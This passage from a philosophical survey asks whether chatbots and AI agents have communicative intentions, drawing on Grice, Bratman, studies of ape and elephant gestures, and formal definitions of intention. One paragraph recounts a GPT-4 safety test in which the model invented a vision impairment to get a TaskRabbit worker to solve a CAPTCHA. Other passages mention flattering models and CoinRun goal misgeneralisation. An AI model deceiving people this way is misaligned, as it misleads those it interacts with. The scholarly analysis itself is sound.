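Other interpretationist evidence comes from naming. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the idea that language models only transmit what people have already written, as a library or a photocopier does. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If the name was new, nobody in the training text had used it for him, so the model cannot have copied the reference from that text.

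A model can name things that did not exist until it made them. For example, it can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name the parts and then describe the picture using those names. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory, which is the standard one, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular individual. If models have intentions, the names they introduce work just as ours do.

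Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human's intention, most obviously that of the user who typed the request, could instead explain why "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. They judge that the name would still refer to him if a random word generator had happened to produce the same request and fed it to the model, although no user would have intended anything.

They then ask whether the hypothesis of beliefs, desires and intentions explains a model's behaviour well, judging it by three criteria:

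- accuracy, or how often its predictions come true
- power, or how wide a range of circumstances it covers
- tractability, or how easily we can derive a prediction from it

Saying that an apple "desires" to reach the ground has little explanatory power, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple has that desire. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched patterns in its input, might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its blunders better than attributing beliefs to it. By contrast, a modern model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training data explain this in principle, but nobody can easily derive the answer from them, whereas we can predict it immediately by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor. Lederman and Mahowald would expect interpretationists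 to stop attributing such beliefs to a model if it contradicted itself about everything.

The argument from names rests on an intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre even though nobody meant it to, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for denying that it does. We could say that a reader who knows the period works out who fits the description, as one solves a riddle, and that the name refers to nobody until a reader adopts it. They claim only that the examples provide some evidence of intentions. Even if we accept that claim, the intention is to use a name for someone, which is much less than an intention to tell a reader about him. Frankish could treat this intention as a step in the chat game, since he allows that a model may have further desires that serve its desire to play. He and Lederman and Mahowald use the same test and differ mainly in how much they conclude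 from it.

### Intentions as internal states

Representationalists consider a system's internal states as well as whether attributing intentions to it predicts its behaviour. For philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, believing that a test takes ten minutes means having an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*), Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) hold that a system with beliefs, desires and intentions must have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

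Rival theories of representation suggest five requirements for an internal state to count as a representation. The state should carry information about the thing it represents, help cause the system's output, play a part in a familiar kind of reasoning, relate to other states in ways that mirror relations in the world, and result from a process that selected it for doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate programs that use the network's internal activity to predict whether each of the sixty-four squares is black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe can find information that a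 network never uses, which is why the causal requirement matters. Goldstein and Levinstein cite further work indicating that a language model's output would have been different if its internal states had been different.

They conclude that language models meet the first condition because they have robust internal representations. They also report contrary results, such as an analysis according to which the Othello model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles. But representing a board, or arsenic, isn't enough to have an aim, just as a map can represent roads without having a destination.

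They find the evidence on the second condition, dispositions to act, inconclusive. In favour, they cite experiments in which models played economic games and adjusted to their own experience. An earlier ChatGPT model proposed more generous splits after it had been the player who accepts or rejects offers. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a job into parts, write and test the code, and try something else when a plan fails.

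Goldstein and Levinstein then list reasons for doubt about such agents. Users set their goals, each session starts from nothing, and what looks like a goal may be a patchwork of tendencies from pretraining, fine-tuning, the system prompt and the user's instructions. The first doubt is weak, because a clerk whose manager tells her to write to well owners can still intend to inform them. Starting afresh each session would rule out lifelong projects, but not an intention that lasts as long as it takes to write a letter. The patchwork is harder to dismiss. If the chatbot mentions the ten minutes because such letters usually mention something similar, and adds a deadline because raters like a clear next step, it may be wrong to say the chatbot did both to get residents to book.

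Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that slight changes to a request can make a model behave very differently. This makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires. This reply suits a session that produces one letter, because the task is reasonably clear. They also suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the variation, with the model sometimes saying what it does not believe. But almost any reply might please someone, so this explanation fits too many behaviours unless somebody can find out independently what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to do this, because researchers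 have complete access to a model's internal activity and can examine it.

### The case against implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) examine how models work in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that words need suitable intentions behind them to have meaning and that language models have none. Whether meaning requires an intention is a separate dispute, but their argument that models have no intentions matters here because they set quite a low standard for having one.

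For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, implicit attitudes are enough. A speaker does not need explicit attitudes, which consist of concepts and which she could put into words. A child can talk without the concept of a convention. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She has two concepts that go with the word "bat", one of the flying mammal and one of the sports equipment. Suppose she says this because she believes that the mammal is stuck. Her implicit intention to say that the mammal is stuck consists in the fact that this thought explains her words. If the object is really a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone else can see what it is. They give four reasons why nothing similar could be true of a language model.

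Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with tokenisation. Software splits text into tokens by merging characters that often occur together, and the results need not match words or other units of meaning. They infer that information about which units are meaningful is lost before the network receives any input. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it cannot encode that its numbers stand for language. But common tokenisers are reversible, so the original text can be fully recovered from the tokens. The tokens don't mark the units of meaning, but neither do the letters on a printed page or the sound waves that reach Sita's ear. It also matters little that other copies of the architecture process proteins, because on their own account an implicit belief consists in a systematic correspondence, which a network could acquire in training without any label identifying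 its input as English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the network encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment. An internal state involving that vector could not determine which of the two the output is about.

This is true only of the vector with which processing begins. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each token starts with an initial embedding that carries no information about its neighbours, and every layer of the network then updates it using the tokens before it. If $E$ assigns the initial vectors and $F_\ell$ is the operation at layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside how the network keeps track of word order, the vector $h_i$ for the $i$-th token develops as follows:

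$$h_i^{(0)} = E(\text{token}_i), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong that a language model encodes a word the same way whatever the context. The vectors for "bat" in its later layers can differ depending on whether the word follows a paragraph about an attic at dusk or a cricket report.

Context-dependent vectors do not by themselves give a model an intention. The formula runs only up to $i$, so in "A bat is stuck in the window" the vector for "bat" cannot draw on the word "window". When a model writes this sentence with nothing before it, there may be no fact about which kind of bat it means, whereas Sita has seen something in the window. The design also shows only that the vectors can differ with context. To find an implicit intention in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense, researchers would have to show that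 the vectors differ according to the two meanings and that this difference explains what the model writes. For example, they could change the internal state and see whether the model then wrote about a cracked handle instead of folded wings. The vectors therefore defeat the claim that a model could not meet the standard, but leave open how often one does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training rewards a model throughout for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the missing token. This is close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, as understanding physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat human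 feedback as another way of specifying the correct continuation. But when developers adjust a model according to people's preferences between whole replies, there need not be a missing token for it to match. Which tendencies this training produces is an open question, and the candidates include telling readers things and flattering them.

Their last reason is that models choose words partly at random. Sita also chooses among words, but all her candidates express what she wants to say. A model's candidates may differ in content, so a random choice early in a sentence can lead to a different claim.

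Randomness by itself does not exclude an intention. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two roads into town still intends to get to town. If the coin decided whether she went at all, we would be less sure that she intended to. It therefore matters how much of the content is left to chance. After "Arsenic has no colour, smell or", a good model will probably give "taste" nearly all the probability, and few repetitions of the request would produce a letter that recommends arsenic. Whether the letter mentions the ten minutes may well depend on the draw. Frankish's chatbot usually had Balzac marry in Berdychiv and once in Paris, which is a difficulty for the claim that it intended to give the right town. An engineer could also remove the chance by setting the temperature to zero, but it would be strange if that alone gave the system intentions. Experiments on forward planning bear more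 directly on whether a message comes before the words, because they look inside the network for later words it has chosen but not yet written.

### Intentions as commitments

On Bratman's theory, an intention involves a commitment that a mere desire lacks. Roughly, an agent that forms an intention commits itself to certain actions and outcomes, and from then on mostly considers options that fit. For example, an official who wants wells tested might send a letter, set up a stall at the market or give a talk at the school. Once the official has decided on a letter, the stall drops out of consideration. The remaining questions are about envelopes and dates, and a proposal that clashes with the letter gets little attention even if it is slightly better. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) uses this theory in arguing that chatbots probably lack communicative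 intentions.

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots lack intentions, but they believe that chatbots' sentences are meaningful anyway, so they are not denying intentions in order to deny meaning. They give three grounds for their view: how chatbots choose, what they aim at, and whether they respond to the success of communication.

Developers tune a chatbot to produce text that scores well on a reward model, a second network trained on people's rankings to grade replies. Stone and Stojnić point out that choosing whatever scores best differs from forming a commitment and then working within it, and that it isn't clear that a chatbot's kind of choice commits it to any outcome. A limit on what a chatbot can say next counts as a commitment only if it comes from something that works like a decision. A chatbot's earlier words do limit its later ones, since a sentence that begins "Arsenic has no"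 can only continue in certain ways, but a marble that has rolled into one groove of a board can't reach the others either, and it has made no commitment.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a speaker in the philosophers' sense aims to express a particular proposition, whereas a reward model scores texts. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey that proposition. It might give them to texts that contain certain words. They imagine a flattering model that opens every answer with "Yes", even when it goes on to contradict the user.

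This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot aims to inform, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks that aim. A university may set a lecturer's pay by student ratings, which depend partly on how entertaining the lectures are, and the lecturer may still intend to teach the theorem. Developers also normally use the reward model during training, and the finished chatbot generates text without it. We therefore can't tell from the grading scheme alone what the trained network aims at, if it aims at anything.

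Stone and Stojnić's remaining reason applies most strongly to the well letter. The ratings used to train a reward model come from paid workers and reflect a mixture of preferences, so the actual reader may not understand or believe a reply that scores well. The chatbot gets no feedback from residents who are puzzled by the letter. A clerk who posts form letters may get none either, but if she learned that people were mistaking the letter for a bill, we would expect her to want to correct it without being told to. A chatbot would rewrite the letter if the official asked, but not otherwise.

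In a footnote, Stone and Stojnić extend this argument to newer systems that use system prompts, retrieved documents, extra text from "agentic" processing and step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In their view, these additions constrain the model's choices or give it more material, but the same reward model still guides the output, so the additions only make it harder to attribute communicative intentions.

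The footnote deals well enough with a chatbot that consults the county's records and then writes one letter, but it is less convincing about an agent that works for weeks towards two hundred tests. Such an agent could keep its plan in a file and read it before each step. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that coding agents often write an explicit plan and then follow it. On a theory that defines intentions by what they do, it hardly matters where the commitment is stored, so the objection that the file is only more text for the model to process has little force. It matters more whether the file guides the agent as a commitment would. To test this, somebody could offer the agent a marginally better scheme halfway through, and later tell it that the laboratory had closed. An agent with an intention should mostly ignore the offer and then revise the plan when it learns of the closure. If it reopened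 every option at each step, or kept booking tests at the closed laboratory, it would not have an intention in Bratman's sense.

Even if a system passed this test, the objection about communication would remain. An agent that counts bookings is responding to whether it persuaded people, which would support attributing a perlocutionary intention to it. We would have comparable evidence that it was trying to tell residents something only if it responded to whether they understood, for instance by reading their replies and clearing up the confusion about the bill.

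### Starting from what chatbots visibly do

Cappelen and Dever start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions, answers them and makes suggestions. If someone asks for the capital of France, it tells them that it is Paris, and if they want a plan for a weekend there, it suggests what to do and in what order. Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to start instead from a system's internal workings or a theory of mind. We discover that other people have minds without probing their neurons or settling on such a theory, and they see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently.

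From this they argue in steps that most people would accept for humans. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions. Anything that performs actions has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals. They claim that each step is a reasonable inference that it would take strong evidence to overturn, not that it holds by definition. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

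Cappelen and Dever usefully answer some hasty denials that language models have intentions. They argue that being autocomplete doesn't make a model just autocomplete, any more than being a basketball player makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. They also point out that blunders don't show the absence of a mind, since children and adults blunder all the time.

The obvious objection, which they acknowledge, is that we assume what is in dispute if we start by observing that ChatGPT answers questions. A railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves in the weak sense that a traveller can find out by looking at it, but nobody thinks the timetable performs a speech act. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, we cannot infer that it acts. In the strong sense, answering means saying something in order to tell the person who asked. We could infer an intention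 if ChatGPT answered in this sense, but Frankish, who attributes plenty of beliefs to ChatGPT, would deny that we have observed it doing so.

ChatGPT clearly does far more than a timetable. It handles questions that nobody foresaw and accepts corrections, and a sceptic has to explain this. Frankish does so with the chat game, and Cappelen and Dever would have to show that their explanation is better. This behaviour is also better evidence about the conversation that produced the letter than about the letter itself. The official asked for something and got it, so the chatbot might be said to have answered the official. The residents asked for nothing and never exchanged a word with the chatbot. To argue from its behaviour that it meant to tell them about arsenic, we would need observations that both sides could describe without using "tell" or "answer", such as whether it changes what it writes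 when a reader fails to respond.

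## Behavioural tests from the study of animal communication

A monkey cannot explain what it meant by a call, so biologists have tried for over forty years to work out from behaviour alone whether animals signal with a purpose. They check, for example, whether an animal signals when nobody is there to see it, and whether it tries something else when its first attempt fails. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT tells anyone anything could still agree on observations like these.

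### One alarm call, four interpretations

Vervet monkeys give acoustically different alarm calls for predators that hunt in different ways (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996). When one monkey gives the leopard call, others run into the trees. Dennett, whose intentional stance the previous section described, used vervets as his example in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). He sorted the possible explanations of a call into orders by how many nested mental states each one involves. Suppose a monkey named Tom gives the leopard call and another, Sam, hears it.

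- **Zero order:** Tom has no purpose. The leopard alarms him and the call comes out, like the yelp of someone who picks up a hot coal.
- **First order:** Tom wants Sam to run into the trees. If so, he should keep quiet when no other monkey is near, whereas a zero-order Tom would call anyway.
- **Second order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard. He should then stop calling once she has seen it, even if she is still on the ground. A first-order Tom would go on until she moved.
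- **Third order:** Tom wants Sam to believe that he wants her to run. It should then matter to him that she notices he is calling to her. If she spotted the leopard herself and ran, a second-order Tom would have all he wanted, but a third-order Tom would not.

On the usual reading, Grice's account requires a fourth order of intentionality, in which Tom intends Sam to believe that he intends her to believe there is a leopard.

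Dennett reports that a lone vervet that sees a leopard climbs a tree silently, which counts against the simplest zero-order explanation, that vervets call automatically whenever they see a leopard. But evolution could have produced monkeys that call automatically whenever they see both a leopard and another monkey. The evidence for second-order intentions, such as wanting others to believe there is a leopard, is weaker, since Cheney and Seyfarth found that vervets go on calling long after the whole group has seen the predator. Dennett also recounts a fight between two groups in which a monkey on the losing side gave a leopard call when there was no leopard. Both groups ran for the trees and the fight stopped. The monkey may have wanted to deceive the others, but it may instead have learned that this noise ends fights, or it may have called by mistake.

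Chimpanzees provide better evidence for the first order. In *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (2013), Schel, Townsend and colleagues showed wild chimpanzees a moving model python. Two of the chimpanzees' three types of alarm call had features that researchers had used to argue that ape gestures are intentional. The chimpanzees called more when friends arrived, but not when other chimpanzees did. When they stopped calling depended on the safety of the others, not on their own.

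### What researchers look for in ape gestures

Most of this research concerns gestures. *GesturalOrigins*, a guide to recording them, defines a gesture as a "mechanically ineffective" movement used to achieve a social goal. An ape that pulls a banana out of a keeper's hand is not gesturing, but one that holds out an open palm is, because the palm works only if the keeper responds. To decide whether an ape gestures on purpose, primatologists borrowed four main criteria from research on infants who cannot yet talk:

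1. The ape gestures when a recipient is present, and uses visible gestures when the recipient can see them.
2. It waits for a response. *Elephant gestural communication during agonistic interactions*, which applies the same criterion to elephants, requires a pause of at least one second in which the animal watches the recipient and does nothing else.
3. If the gesture fails, the ape repeats it or tries another.
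4. It stops once it has apparently got what it wanted.

In *Orangutans Modify Their Gestural Signaling According to Their Audience's Comprehension*, Cartmill and Byrne (2007) tested the last two criteria on six captive females. A keeper sat facing the orangutan with a food she liked, such as a banana, and one she normally ignored, such as celery, both out of her reach. He did nothing for 30 seconds, however much she gestured. He then gave her all of the food she liked, half of it, or the other food, and did nothing for another 60 seconds. Each orangutan had one trial of each kind, making 18 trials in all.

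When they got the whole banana, five of the six orangutans stopped gesturing and the sixth gestured only once more. All six kept gesturing in the other two conditions. After half a banana they tended to repeat gestures they had already used, while after celery they used more new gestures and avoided repeating the old ones. Cartmill and Byrne compare this to charades, where a player repeats a mime if the guesses are close and tries a different one if they are far off. They also checked two simpler explanations. The orangutans gestured more after half a banana than after celery, so those that got a whole one had probably not stopped just because they were eating. The gaps between gestures also tended to get longer while the keeper sat still, which doesn't look like mounting frustration.

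Learning from reward is harder to rule out. An animal that repeats whatever was just followed by food and drops whatever wasn't would behave in much the same way, without any idea of what the keeper had understood. Cartmill and Byrne reply that these gestures fail most of the time in daily life, yet the orangutans keep using them, so the change lasts only for one exchange. That makes slow learning unlikely, but the orangutans could still be adjusting quickly to whatever has just worked.

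Chimpanzees show the same general pattern as orangutans. *Intentionality as Measured in the Persistence and Elaboration of Communication by Chimpanzees* (Leavens, Russell and Hopkins, 2005) reports an earlier experiment of this kind with 29 chimpanzees, which persisted and varied their signals unless they received the whole banana.

The results for elephants were less clear. In *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication*, Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues (2025) tested 17 elephants in 51 trials, using a tray of apples and an empty tray. Only one of the 313 recorded gestures came after the experimenter had left. As predicted, the elephants gestured more after getting one apple than after getting all of them, but getting the empty tray had no clear effect on how much they persisted. Eleuteri and colleagues suggest that the elephants may have taken the empty tray as a refusal.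 That is plausible, but if persisting can show that an animal has a goal and giving up can show that it has understood a refusal, almost any result could count in favour of intention. The same ambiguity arises when an ape gets celery, since it may have been misunderstood or refused.

Controls also exclude less than they seem to. In *Begging with a Purpose?*, Dasgupta, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) ran 360 trials with wild Hanuman langurs in West Bengal. The experimenter held up bread in half of the trials and an empty hand in the other half. Depending on the site, the langurs begged in 77 to 100 per cent of the trials with bread, and never when the hand was empty. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that this rules out simple learned association. It rules out an association with the person or the raised arm, but a langur could have learned that begging gets it food when there is bread.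 The researchers could not safely test for waiting or persistence, because a langur kept waiting for its bread might attack.

### Dropping Grice's higher orders

These experiments mostly test for first-order intentions, and some researchers think biologists should test only for those. Townsend, Koski and colleagues, in *Exorcising Grice's ghost* (2017), argue that the search for higher orders has held the subject back. Young children find thoughts about thoughts about thoughts difficult, and even adults do not automatically work out what others believe when they talk, so the usual reading of Grice probably overstates what human communication takes. Townsend and colleagues instead propose three conditions, none of which requires either party to think about the other's mind. The signaller must act with a goal, it must voluntarily direct signals at a recipient as a means to that goal, and the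 signals must regularly change the recipient's behaviour in ways that help to achieve it.

The researchers admit that each marker alone has a simpler explanation. An animal may have learned to signal only when it can see a face, or may keep signalling because it is still upset. They therefore ask for several markers of the same signal, which make a simpler explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

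Richard Moore, whose undemanding version of Grice's account was discussed earlier, co-wrote the paper. Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, objects that Moore's version is unstable, that it collapses into communication that isn't Gricean, and that it doesn't explain how the full human kind of communication could develop from it. Olivier Morin makes a related complaint in *Exit Ghost?*, arguing that Grice's followers can explain what makes people receptive to one another's words, while the new framework has so far ignored the question.

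The limits of the proposal matter more for the well letter than this dispute does. Battich explains that Moore can do without the concept of belief because he concentrates on simple directives such as "give me the food" or "go away", where the signaller wants the recipient to do something and the recipient's beliefs may not matter. Nearly all the experiments above concern requests for food. A system that met every criterion might be asking residents to book a test, but meeting the criteria would not show that it was informing them about arsenic. It also would not show that the system wanted residents to recognise what it was doing, because such wants are deliberately left out of the three conditions.

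### Applying the criteria to chatbots and agents

The table shows how each criterion would apply to a chatbot in conversation and to an agent that sends letters and email. The last column gives explanations that do not involve a goal.

| Criterion | Chatbot in conversation | Agent that sends messages | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals to a recipient who is present and attending | No good analogue: it writes whenever the software passes it a request, and cannot tell whether anybody reads the reply | It could check whether a letter came back undelivered before writing again | A developer's instruction to check |
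| Waits for a response | It always "waits", because the software gives the user the next turn | It could leave residents a week to reply and then look at the bookings | A timer, or a turn structure that developers imposed |
| Repeats or changes the signal after failure | It rephrases when a user is confused | It could send a different letter to households that have not booked | Training on dialogues in which people rephrase, or an instruction to follow up |
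| Stops once the goal is met | Each reply ends whether or not the reader understood it | It could stop writing to households that have booked | A program that removes them from the mailing list |

The second criterion is useless for a chatbot because of its turn structure. An ape that pauses could have kept gesturing, but a chatbot that has finished its reply cannot write to the user again until the software runs it again. An agent that controls its own timing has more opportunity to show what its goal is. Townsend and colleagues suggest testing animals by making the goal come about sooner or later than expected, and the same test could be used on such an agent. Suppose an agent is sending residents letters about getting their wells tested, and a poster leads them to fill all the appointments before the second letter goes out. An agent that wanted the wells tested should cancel that letter,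 while one that was only following a schedule would send it.

Changing the message after failure is the most promising criterion, and the best-known example comes from a safety test of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to reason privately, the model wrote "I should make up an excuse for why I cannot solve CAPTCHAs", then told him that it had a vision impairment. In an earlier work, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner say they think this might challenge the claim that such models are intrinsically incapable of communicative intentions.

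The excuse looks second-order, since it works only if the worker believes something false. But like the vervet's false alarm, it is a single incident, and Millière and Buckner themselves call it an anecdote. Other researchers had no access to the system, so they could not check how often it did such things or whether it would have done them without the prompt to reason.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) draws a warning for AI research from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiasm for this work collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded and statistically analysed every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. Terrace found that Nim had often just copied signs a trainer had made a moment earlier, which a collection of Nim's best moments would not have revealed.

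### Checking and repairing understanding

Researchers have collected more systematic evidence on how chatbots deal with misunderstanding. Linguists use "grounding" to mean what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, such as asking "Which one do you mean?" or saying "I see".

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) took recorded conversations between people, including teaching sessions and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, and had language models write turns in place of a person. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. The models produced fewer of these than people had, and tended to write as though both sides already understood each other. Training on people's preferences between replies reduced the number further.

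*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, compared logs of real chatbot conversations with conversations between people. The chatbots were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures of this kind also predicted that a conversation would break down later. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, because one of the three datasets, MultiWOZ, consists of people making bookings, such as for hotels and restaurants, which requires asking for details like the number of guests.

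Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied recovery by splitting instructions into pieces and revealing one per turn. Across six kinds of task, models did 39 per cent worse on average than when they got the full instructions at once. They often guessed at missing details early and kept those guesses after later turns contradicted them. All these studies used models that newer ones have replaced, so their figures may not hold for current assistants.

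Most of these measures test whether a chatbot checks that it has understood the user, so they reveal little about whether it cares if the user understands it. The ape experiments test whether the signaller notices that its recipient has failed to understand and does something about it. A chatbot could be good at this even if it rarely asks clarifying questions. A shortage of questions is also weak evidence about intentions when training discourages them. If people prefer replies that get on with the task, a chatbot will learn to guess what they mean. Developers could also train a chatbot to end every reply with "Does that make sense?", which would be weak evidence that it cares about the answer.

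### When the markers come from human text

The main difficulty in using these criteria for language models is that the models, unlike orangutans, have trained on millions of conversations in which people notice a misunderstanding and try again. A model can therefore show the markers because people show them, whether or not it has the goals that the markers indicate in apes. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have raised the same worry about tests of sentience, and call it the gaming problem.

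The difficulty also undermines the remedy that Townsend and colleagues propose, which is to look for several markers together. Suppose that each of the four markers has a three in ten chance of appearing in an animal that has no goal, and that each would need its own separate explanation. The chance of finding all four is then

$$0.3^4 \approx 0.008,$$

or less than one in a hundred. These numbers are invented, and an animal's markers are not fully independent either, since strong emotion could explain both why it persists and why it stops. But for a language model, imitation of human text could explain all four at once. Finding a fourth marker after the first three would then hardly make a goal more likely.

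The best reply is that a signal's origin doesn't determine how it is used. Primatologists disagree about where ape gestures come from. *The origin of great ape gestural forms* compares the views that apes learn them by interacting with one another, that they inherit the whole repertoire, and that similar gestures arise because apes have similar bodies and goals. Yet researchers who think apes inherit their gestures still ask whether an ape uses them intentionally, and look at how flexibly it uses them. Similarly, people learn "Dear neighbour" from other people's letters and then use it to address their own neighbours.

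This reply is right about phrases, but a model can also copy the pattern of use. Human text shows people saying "let me put it another way" just after someone looks puzzled. To tell copying from a goal, researchers would need failures that human dialogue does not show a model how to handle. For example, an agent could send instructions to readers whose responses come back only as arbitrary codes, one meaning that the reader had followed half the instructions and another that the reader had misread them completely. The agent would have to work out which was which from what happened next. Suppose it then repeated parts of its message after the first code and tried a different message after the second, much as the orangutans did with their gestures, and reversed this when the experimenters swapped the codes. Imitation of human conversations would then be a much poorer explanation. This result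 would justify a first-order reading of the agent's messages, and the experimenters could go on to ask whether it wanted readers to believe its instructions or only to carry them out.

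## Aiming at an effect in readers

A first-order reading of a system's messages is that the system wants readers to respond in a certain way. People can easily adopt this reading too soon. A text may affect people, and may even have reached them for that reason, without anything that composed it aiming at the effect.

### Effect, selection, function and aim

The well letter led the resident to use bottled water for a month, though as far as we know nobody chose the words to bring that about.

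Suppose the county had first posted ten versions of the letter to a few households each, and then sent everyone else the version that brought in the most bookings. The county would have chosen that letter for its effect on readers, even if a program had made the ten versions by shuffling sentences at random. The sentence about the ten minutes would then reach most residents because it gets people to book, but only the county, and not the program that put the sentence there, would have been trying to persuade anybody.

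A developer could apply the same selection to the system that writes the letters, by adjusting a model's weights for months towards whatever brings in bookings. The model would then have the function of getting people to book, in roughly the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood, because both are built as they are as a result of what earlier versions did. But a thing can have a function without responding to whether it succeeds, as when a smoke alarm, whose function is to wake people, keeps ringing in an empty house.

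A system aims at bookings if it chooses its words because it expects them to lead to bookings. An agent built to sort invoices might try to get residents to book, using an argument nobody has used before, and fail. It would have the aim without the function, the history of selection or the effect.

Training a system for an effect doesn't guarantee that it will aim at that effect. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the trained player, it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Training had rewarded it for getting the coin, but it had learned to go right. A model trained on bookings might similarly have learned to write short sentences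 and set a deadline, and it would keep doing so after every resident had booked.

### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

If an orangutan stops gesturing once she has the whole banana, we have some reason to think she was gesturing to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base a definition of intention on a similar idea. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good as the one it took, by the agent's own standards, if that outcome had been certain anyway.

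Ward and colleagues adopt the same idea and illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

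Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal version compares an action $a$ with a reference set $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ of things the agent could have done instead. The agent intends to affect the outcomes $O$ by doing $a$ if there is a set $O'$ that includes $O$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u \mid a\right] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\left[u \mid a',\ O' \text{ fixed as it would be under } a\right],$$

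and no smaller set does. Here $u$ is the agent's utility, a number for how good the agent finds a result, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the ways the agent thinks the world might be. The ban on smaller sets excludes by-products such as the car. The set $O'$ may be larger than $O$ because an agent can have several reasons. A writer who wants residents both to book and to think well of the county might still send a letter if the bookings were certain, and would lose the reason to write only if both outcomes were.

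An invented example shows how the definition works. A system can send the residents either a frank letter or an urgent one, and it values each by

$$\text{value} = \text{quality} + 10 \times \text{share of residents persuaded}.$$

| Letter | Quality | Share persuaded | Value | Value if half are persuaded whatever it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 20% | 10 | 13 |
| Urgent | 6 | 50% | 11 | 11 |

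The system sends the urgent letter because its value is 11 and the frank letter's is 10. If half the residents were going to be persuaded whatever it sent, the frank letter's value would be 13 and the urgent letter's would still be 11. The system would then have sent the frank letter, so it intended to persuade residents. If the quality were instead fixed at 6, the frank letter's value would fall to 8 and the system would still send the urgent one, so the lower quality was a side effect.

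Another system might choose letters only by how much raters approve of them. Suppose raters give the frank letter a 7 and the urgent one a 9, perhaps because they expect the urgent one to persuade people. This system also sends the urgent letter, and it would do so even if half the residents were going to be persuaded anyway, because the ratings would be the same. It therefore did not intend to persuade residents. If both letters had been sure to get a 9, it would have had no reason to prefer the urgent one, so it did intend to get the raters' approval. A resident who received the urgent letter could not tell which of the two systems had sent it.

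Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending to bring about a particular outcome, and require it to be the best one that the agent thinks its action might have. Ward and colleagues argue that this goes wrong for an algorithm that picks videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as a very long session. The algorithm cannot send anyone to sleep, yet on this definition that is the outcome it intends, and it does not intend the viewing that it really causes. Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular circumstances. If an agent follows the policy $\pi$, their condition is that for some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$,

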